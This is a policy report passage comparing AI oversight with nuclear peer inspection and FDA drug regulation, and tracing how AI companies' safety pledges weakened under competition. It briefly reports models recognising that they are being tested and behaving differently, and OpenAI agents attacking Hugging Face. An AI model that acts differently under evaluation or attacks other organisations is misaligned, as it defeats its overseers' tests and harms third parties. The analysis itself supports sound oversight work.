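This was a serious worry in the late 1990s, when states began to open their electricity markets and utilities started to sell reactors to companies that depended on income from selling power. NEI (1999) reported that the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was among the first to find a buyer. According to NEI (2000), its chief executive had told analysts in January 1998 that competition was the best thing to happen to the industry in a long time. But critics feared that the new owners would cut maintenance and delay repairs.

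The economist Catherine Hausman tested this in "Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety" (2014). About half of American reactors had moved from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers. She compared their records before and after the move with those of reactors that stayed with utilities, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' radiation exposure and serious violations of NRC rules. She found no sign that safety had got worse, and some measures had improved, even though the reactors were producing more. One likely reason is that an independent producer lost income when a reactor broke down, while a regulated utility could often pass the cost on to its customers.

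Her result is good evidence that a profit motive need not make a hazardous plant less safe. But the new owners still belonged to INPO, shared liability and answered to the NRC, so the result doesn't show how profit-seeking owners would behave without those constraints. Her data also concern fairly common events, and a company could have fewer breakdowns while neglecting a danger that causes no smaller problems before a disaster.

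Recent results are hard for outsiders to check. INPO wants to halve by 2030 the number of what it calls consequential events, which can be forerunners of worse ones. In its January 2025 chapter for the NRC, it described this as "proving to be challenging". A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true, but the detailed data are confidential.

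### Davis-Besse, 2002

In August 2001, after inspectors had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lids of similar reactors, the NRC asked operators to check theirs. NRC staff drafted an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its spring refuelling. The two sides agreed that the plant would shut down on 16 February 2002.

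In March workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick had held back the cooling water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and the lining had begun to bulge. If it had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay. He also found that staff had in effect wanted absolute proof of danger before ordering one. The company had misled the NRC about its earlier inspections, and it later admitted this and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The plant stayed shut for two years.

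Peer inspection had failed too. The corrosion had probably continued for at least four years, so INPO's teams would have visited during that time. They relied on much the same records as the NRC and had little reason to suspect a plant that ran well. INPO later called the discovery a "defining moment". It had every plant discuss the case with its managers, investigate unexplained readings and examine its own safety culture, and in 2003 it started specialised inspections for leaks and corrosion. The response was thorough, but it came after a worker had found the hole more or less by accident during a repair.

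### Fukushima, 2011

Japan had peer inspection as well. In 2005, its nuclear companies set up an institute modelled partly on INPO. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) also belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body for peer review that the industry founded after the Chernobyl accident.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami of about 14 metres then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. TEPCO had prepared for waves of less than 6 metres, although its engineers had calculated in 2008 that one of more than 15 metres was possible. Peer reviewers at the time focused on how staff ran a plant and largely ignored whether its design could withstand a disaster.

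A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "man-made" in July 2012 and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami could knock out all power at the site. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and the companies had successfully lobbied the regulator to weaken or delay new rules. Japan's peer reviewers therefore had no strong regulator to back them. The operators had not pooled their liability either. After the accident, the government made them all pay into a compensation fund.

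Japan's other nuclear operators still suffered for TEPCO's failure. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, and Germany had decided to close all of its own. Japanese operators depended on each other's safety just as American ones did, so a shared danger evidently isn't enough to make companies police each other well.

### The American regulator since 2025

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy in May 2025, one of which required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite most of its rules and reconsider its radiation limits. In June he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. Supporters of the orders argue that slow licensing has kept safe new designs off the market. But the NRC may find it harder to refuse a licence or close a plant when its commissioners can lose their jobs for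 displeasing the president, and INPO has always depended on the NRC's willingness to do so.

Place told Gallier that the orders had not changed INPO's direction or its work with the NRC. He was less certain about new companies. Some are seeking authorisation from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC, and INPO hadn't decided what it would do for their reactors. INPO also had little contact with some developers, many of them planning very small reactors. The NRC's training rule, which gives accreditation its legal force, covers only plants licensed under certain NRC regulations. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not normally pay into the liability pool either. An accident at one of them could damage the whole industry's reputation, but its owner would be under less pressure to accept inspection than older companies were.

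### AI companies' own arrangements

The AI industry's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and managing risks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. INPO does this kind of work too, but it also inspects and grades its members, which the Forum does not do.

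In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

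| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | Embedded evaluators | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines a company | INPO staff and experts from other operators | Nobody | An outside organisation | An external auditor |
| What comes out | Improvements to make and a private grade | Guidance and shared information | At Anthropic, published assessments with some redactions | No audit results known |
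| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums and pressure from other executives | None | Bad publicity | No legal penalty |
| Position in early December 2026 | In operation since 1979 | In operation since 2023 | Under way at Anthropic; no similar account from OpenAI | Signed, with no published audit known |

Anthropic has done the most. The six METR employees it admitted in October have far better access than most outside evaluators had a few months earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. When companies did show evaluators more, they could heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. But Anthropic still controls some of the evidence, as its redactions to METR's October assessment show.

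METR's staff are specialists from a non-profit rather than peers from another AI company, so Anthropic can protect its secrets more easily and METR has no competing product to favour. But an INPO team includes people who run reactors and take what they learn back to their own plants. METR also can't compare Anthropic with OpenAI as INPO compares plants unless it has similar access to both. An organisation with staff in every frontier company could give each chief executive a private grade for their company.

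AI companies share the consequences of each other's accidents only in part. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, members of Congress proposed investigation boards that would cover the whole industry. But a business that loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic or Google, whereas a Pennsylvania household in 1979 could not switch utilities. A small accident may therefore benefit a company's competitors. Only an accident bad enough to bring strict regulation, or to make customers wary of AI in general, would clearly hurt them all.

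The companies have no liability pool. If the five signatories that train frontier models (Nvidia mainly makes chips) pooled $16 billion as reactor owners do, each would owe about $3.2 billion. That is small beside Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, but large enough to give each company a financial reason to look into the others' safety. The pool would not cover a catastrophe as costly as Fukushima, which Japan's government has estimated at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Some insurers want to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. An insurer that covers these risks would have a reason to demand inspections, as the nuclear industry's insurer does.

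Companies that hire their own auditors may also look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to prevent this, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. INPO's members can't look for a more lenient inspector because INPO has no competitor.

The accord and the evaluators' access also lack the backing of a regulator like the NRC. No American agency licenses frontier models or has a general power to make a company stop training one. A company could ignore the accord, and Anthropic could end METR's access, without losing its insurance or its right to operate.

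## Medicines: proof before sale

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and that it works. This is called pre-market approval. If the evidence is inadequate, the FDA can refuse approval without showing that the medicine is dangerous. A century ago, the government had to prove its case against the seller. Congress shifted the burden of proof to the seller in two steps, each after a disaster.

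### How the burden of proof moved

The first federal drug law, of 1906, made sellers name certain dangerous ingredients on the label but did little about false promises. From 1912, the government could act against a false claim of a cure only if it proved that the seller intended fraud. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that some diabetics took instead of insulin. When the FDA seized it in the 1930s, the maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with the writers' death certificates, which gave diabetes as the cause. The court decided the maker had not intended fraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

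From 1905 the American Medical Association ran a voluntary scheme that charged manufacturers a fee to check their drugs. Only drugs that earned its seal could be advertised in its journal. The scheme had some success against exaggerated claims, but the association could not force manufacturers to run trials. It dropped the seal in 1955, and advertising in its journals grew rapidly.

In 1937 the chief chemist of S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). People drank about six gallons of it, and more than 100 died, many of them children. Selling an untested poison was legal, so the FDA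 could seize the remaining stock only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years. It passed after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The agency had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did not object in time, the company could sell the drug, so an overworked agency could let a drug through by default.

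This might have happened with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who handled the American application, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, which delayed the deadline. Meanwhile, thousands of babies abroad were born with missing or shortened limbs. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the company seeking approval had already given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and 17 babies born with deformities in the United States were linked to it. Many of the patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

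Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry, mainly about prices. Companies defended their prices by pointing to the cost of their research, which drew attention to the quality of that research. The FDA's chief counsel later recalled that a company would hand out samples and doctors would write back with comments such as "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine".

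After thalidomide, Congress passed Kefauver's bill unanimously in October 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug worked, get the consent of the people they tested it on, and wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The law required only "substantial evidence", a fairly low standard in American law, but the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. According to Junod, the industry agreed to these words without realizing how much they mattered. Congress had not defined the terms, so experts could decide what an adequate study was.

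Congress also made the FDA re-examine the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. Thirty expert panels reviewed them, and the FDA removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations. Doctors had been prescribing some of these for years, evidently without learning from experience that they didn't work.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Purpose |
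|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Nobody | To find out whether it is reasonably safe to try on people |
| Phase 1 | Usually 20 to 80 people | To study side effects at different doses |
| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | To get the first controlled evidence that it works |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | To weigh its benefits against its risks |
| FDA review | Nobody new | To check the company's evidence and decide |
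| After approval | Everyone who uses it | To find rare or slow harms |

Before phase 1, the company must send the FDA its animal data and a plan for the first trial, and an ethics board must approve the plan. In the best phase 2 and phase 3 trials, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo. If doctors chose, they would tend to give the new drug to healthier patients, which would make it look better than it is. Ideally, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting which until the trial ends.

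FDA's *Step 3* reports that 25 to 30 per cent of drugs in phase 3 trials get past that stage. Industry surveys usually give a higher figure, but many drugs still fail. Companies pay for these expensive trials only when they expect the drug to succeed, so even well-informed developers are often wrong about their own products.

The company then sends the FDA the results of all its trials, including the failures, and the agency's own statisticians reanalyse the data. The FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in any one trial, so the chance of two flukes in two trials is 1 in 1,600. Reviewers need to know about every trial because the chance of at least two flukes would rise to about 1 in 80 if the company ran seven.

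Even perfect trials miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000. A drug that millions take could still injure thousands, so companies must keep reporting serious side effects after approval.

### Careers outside the companies

The 1962 law created a demand for people who could design trials and find faults in them. Before then, the industry and the FDA had few such people. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, remembered seeing applications with no written plan for the trial and almost never seeing a plan for the statistics.

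Universities, government and the industry developed the standards together. William Beaver, a pharmacologist at Georgetown University, is credited with first drafting the rules on what counts as a well-controlled study. FDA reviewers published hundreds of critiques of old studies, and in the late 1970s the agency worked with outside advisers on nearly 30 guidelines for testing particular kinds of drug. Specialists founded the Society for Clinical Trials in 1978. Government research money paid for many of the university posts. A statistician could now spend a career judging medicines without working for a company that sold them. The companies had to hire similar people because their applications had to satisfy the reviewers.

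Field-building in AI safety has mostly increased the supply of researchers, through courses, fellowships and grants, while in medicine the drug laws increased demand for them. If a company could not release a model until outside reviewers accepted its safety evidence, it would need many more people who could produce such evidence, and the reviewing organization would need people who could find flaws in it.

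But the separation from industry is incomplete. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced FDA staff who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 were working for drug companies or advising them. Reviewers who hope for such a job may be reluctant to antagonize drug companies.

### What sponsors leave out

FDA reviewers see all the trials behind an application, but doctors mostly read journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA records with journal publications for 12 antidepressants, using 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

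| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials looked positive, compared with 51 per cent in the FDA's files, and the drugs looked 32 per cent more effective on average. The study does not show whether companies held papers back or journals rejected them. It also does not show that the drugs were useless, since the FDA had approved all 12 after seeing the failed trials.

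*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, but 23 of these appeared in articles that pooled several trials. Those articles gave separate results against placebo for only about a fifth of the 23, so readers still could not see most of the failures.

Authors can also choose which outcomes to emphasise after seeing the results. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 depression trials, including the original 74. Ten negative trials were published as positive because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or changed which outcome counted as the main one. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of seeming to help on any one measure, it has about a 22 per cent chance of doing so on at least one of ten independent measures.

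Trial registration is meant to prevent this. Before starting a trial, researchers record it in a public register, along with the main outcome they plan to measure. In 1997 Congress ordered that an American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, be created. From 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials, and a 2007 law required results to be posted for many trials.

Reporting then improved, at least for antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 47 per cent of the negative trials accurately, up from 11 per cent, and exaggerated the drugs' effects about half as much as before. The update covers only 30 trials and can't show whether registration or other changes caused the improvement. One of the drugs, vilazodone, had two positive trials and five negative ones.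 Journals published only the positive trials, and none of the negative ones had a registry number.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered before publication, and 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 showed such a benefit. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which researchers might once have presented as the main result.

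This evidence for registration is weaker than it looks, and Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that it cannot show cause. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Trials registered before publication were also not necessarily registered before they began. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the register opened in 2000, so registration could hardly have influenced their original plans. At most, it stopped the authors of those trials from changing the main outcome near the end.

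Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined findings from 75 papers on whether company funding biases results. Company-sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely than others to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34 per cent more likely to draw favourable conclusions. There was too little evidence to reach a conclusion about harms. The usual signs of poor method did not explain the gap, and company trials were better at keeping patients and researchers unaware of who got which treatment. A sponsor can still favour its drug by comparing it with a weak rival or choosing a flattering outcome to measure. The review also could not rule out that companies pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work.

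Company-funded trials can be compared more closely with other trials when they test similar treatments. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined such comparisons, covering 2,725 trials, and found no clear overall effect of company funding. But where the funder was likely to have influenced the design, analysis or reporting, trials exaggerated benefits by about 12 per cent. This last result comes from a subgroup and needs confirmation. If it holds, who controls a study matters more than who pays for it, which is relevant to AI evaluators who accept help from the companies they examine.

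Most highly cited trials with company funding still favour the sponsor's product. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results for 279 of the 303 trials funded by companies alone and 85 of the 106 with mixed funding. Successful trials attract more citations, so these figures overstate how often trials succeed overall.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after a six-month review. The drug was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, people on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as people on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The published article omitted three heart attacks in the Vioxx group because the trial stopped counting heart problems before it stopped counting stomach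 problems.

Before approval, the FDA could have kept Vioxx off the market by finding the evidence insufficient. Once millions of people were taking the drug, the agency had the full figures but no power to order a new warning, so it had to negotiate one with Merck. The label changed in April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with placebo. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order label changes and further trials.

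### Fees, deadlines and the cost of delay

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA a fee for each application, and in return the agency has promised to meet review deadlines. Fees now cover roughly two thirds of its spending on regulating human medicines. Companies pay whether or not the FDA approves their drugs. But Congress has to renew the system every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, which gives companies influence over how the agency works.

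Deadlines may also lead to hasty decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter's team found a similar pattern in a larger 2012 analysis. Difficult applications take longer, so haste may not explain the whole difference.

Other critics make the opposite charge, that the FDA kills people by being slow. Since the 1970s they have complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans waited years for medicines that Europeans already had. Reviewers have reason to be cautious, because approving a harmful drug can bring questions from Congress, while the patients who die waiting for a good one can't be identified. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee system had saved the equivalent of 140,000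 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had cost at most about 56,000. Their estimate depends heavily on how much patients gained from the new drugs, but it supports a serious case that delay can do more harm than the occasional bad approval.

During the AIDS epidemic, patients who expected to die before the trials ended demanded earlier access. In 1987 the FDA created a way for some of them to get experimental drugs outside the trials. In 1992 it formally allowed faster approval based on surrogates, which are measurements such as a blood count that seem to predict whether patients will do better. Surrogates save time but can mislead. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they believed this would prevent sudden deaths. When this was tested in one of the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's set, more of the treated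 patients died.

### System cards as evidence

Frontier AI companies usually publish a system card with a major new model. The company chooses the tests and how hard to try to make the model fail, decides what result would count as too dangerous, and writes the report. Some cards are long and frank about bad behaviour, but a reader can't tell which tests the company ran and left out. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

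AI companies have already reported results selectively when measuring capabilities. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. A company that can test many versions and publish only the best score has the same advantage as a drug company that publishes two of its seven trials. But Chatbot Arena measures popularity. Nobody has compared system cards with companies' complete internal records, as Turner compared journals with FDA files, and no outside body holds such records.

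Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. Most safety tests also measure surrogates, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request in an artificial conversation.

Brundage and colleagues sort outside audits into four levels by how much the auditors must rely on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and findings to expire when a model changes enough to make them unreliable.

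### State institutes that cannot refuse

The government institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023 test some AI models before release. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute. In late 2024 the two institutes published the results of joint tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests covered hacking, biology and software development. The companies gave access voluntarily, and the institutes could report a danger and suggest improvements but could not stop a release.

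The safety field supplied many of the institutes' staff. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. Paul Christiano, whom the American institute appointed as head of AI safety in 2024, had led the 2017 work on training with human feedback and founded the research group from which METR grew. The field also supplied methods, including tests for dangerous capabilities and systematic attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The British institute turned some of this work into Inspect, free testing software that other evaluators also use.

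This is one of field-building's clearest successes, because governments could hardly have started testing so quickly without people who already knew how. The institutes also offer a career judging products outside the companies that make them, as the FDA did for statisticians. But they lack the FDA's power over those companies. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings can release the model anyway and give the institute less access next time, so institutes have reason to be tactful.

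Some governments have gone further. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over models on the European market but does not approve them in advance. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The assessment deals largely with political and otherwise illegal content, so it is a poor guide to how approval would work for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

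### Registering AI tests in advance

An AI company could register its safety tests before running them. The entry would list the model version, the tests, the number of attempts and the result that would count as dangerous. The company would later have to report every result, so outsiders could see which tests it had left out and whether it had changed its threshold for danger. A state institute could keep entries about weapons or hacking confidential, as the FDA does with trade secrets.

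Registration would do less for AI than for medicines if the company still ran the tests itself. A phase 3 trial takes years and needs hundreds or thousands of patients, so nobody can run it in secret beforehand. A company can run many AI tests in an afternoon, adjust the model until it passes, and only then register the test. An outside evaluator could prevent this by keeping some tests secret until the model was final. Because AI tests are so quick, an evaluator can also run a million of them and detect failures far too rare to appear among 3,000 patients, provided the tests resemble real use.

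Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a model that OpenAI was using only internally, so a rule that applied at the point of sale would have come too late. Drug companies have to go to the FDA before they give a new drug to the first volunteer. The AI equivalent would be a registered set of tests before a company lets a new model act on its own inside its systems.

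## What became of AI companies' safety promises under competition

In 2023 the leading AI companies began publishing safety frameworks, in which each company names the dangers it will test its models for and explains what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic made the best-known promise, to stop training a model if its safeguards were not good enough. No law required these promises, and the companies were competing for the same customers, staff and investors.

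### How standards slip without a decision

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation can become unsafe even though nobody in it decides to take more risk. An organisation has to avoid going broke, exhausting its staff and having an accident. Managers cut costs to stay solvent, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs. Both changes tend to bring the organisation closer to an accident, and nobody can see exactly how close. Managers see the budget every month but may work for decades without seeing a disaster.

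The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern, which she called the "normalization of deviance", when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had expected hot gas would never damage them. In 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found a damaged ring. They calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety and accepted the damage. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

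The evening before the January 1986 launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because the forecast was unusually cold. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The launch went ahead, and all seven people on board died. A presidential commission later found that rings had been damaged on 3 of the 20 earlier flights at ring temperatures of about 19°C or more, and on all 4 at about 17°C or less. The people who approved the launch had not made that comparison. Vaughan concluded that they had mostly followed NASA's rules but had come to regard damaged rings as normal.

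Kroll and colleagues add that incentives worsen such drift, because safety work seems to raise costs and delay projects. Staff may also treat safety procedures as ends in themselves and stop asking whether they still reduce the risk.

Enough reasonable exceptions will lower a company's safety standard, even if the company never announces a change. Some changes at AI companies resemble this pattern. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers about six months with GPT-4 but sometimes only days with newer models. That spring, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling the release experimental, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Neither company announced a lower standard, and each decision had an explanation. Shorter testing is also not necessarily worse,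 since automated tests can be faster without losing quality.

### Why it is hard to pause alone

A promise to pause can also fail more suddenly, because a competitor may not pause. Suppose two companies each have a model they cannot yet make safe. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, which combine each company's profit with its share of the danger, and higher scores are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
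|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A continues | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B pauses, A scores 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A scores 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both continue and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused.

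An agreement would help if each company could check that the other had paused, since both prefer a joint pause to a race. A fine of more than 2 for continuing would also help. If the fine were 3, A would score 2 by continuing while B paused, but 3 by pausing too.

But B may not want a joint pause. If it thinks the danger is exaggerated, it might score a joint pause at 1 and a race at 2. It would then have no reason to sign an agreement, and only a fine of more than 4 would make it pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's policy, thinks this is closer to the real situation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

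The table also leaves out safeguards that cost little. A company that can protect its model without falling behind has no dilemma.

### What the companies first promised

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, an idea that Karnofsky and METR had developed that year. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its models at the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

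Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model's abilities outran the safeguards for its level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. But it allowed itself an exception in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it.

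OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, under which it rated the risk from its models, from low to critical, in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. OpenAI promised not to release any model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any that still scored critical.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first.

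### Exceptions for competitors

The companies soon made their strictest promises conditional. METR had suggested this in 2023, because cautious developers might otherwise slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It proposed that a cautious company with careless rivals could continue development, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in version 2.0 of its policy. It could now consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted the measures in its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself an option similar to Anthropic's, but promised to disclose any use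 of it publicly and to check first that using it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers that could hold back a release.

Anthropic also let one promise lapse. In 2023 it committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 but never clearly defined the safeguards for ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of retreating at about that time. Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that month, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, with the exception in a footnote that readers could easily miss.

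### Anthropic drops its pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, presents most of the demanding safeguards for future models as recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

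- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case of that kind, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

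If a careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. That is also when a pause would cost Anthropic the most.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals, such as keeping and analysing records of all the company's critical development work. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

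### The company's reasons

In the policy's introduction, Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that a company without frontier models would have no real credibility when warning about them. This is the weakest of the company's reasons, because any company in a race could give it. It depends on Anthropic being more careful than the others, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge.

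Uncertainty about the risk is a better reason. Anthropic had expected that a model would clearly cross a risk threshold and that the evidence would then persuade governments to act. Instead, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make biological weapons. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks most people would have seen a pause as a false alarm.

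The old policy also seemed impossible to meet. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. People understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. RAND, an American research institute, has concluded that the highest level of security it describes is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

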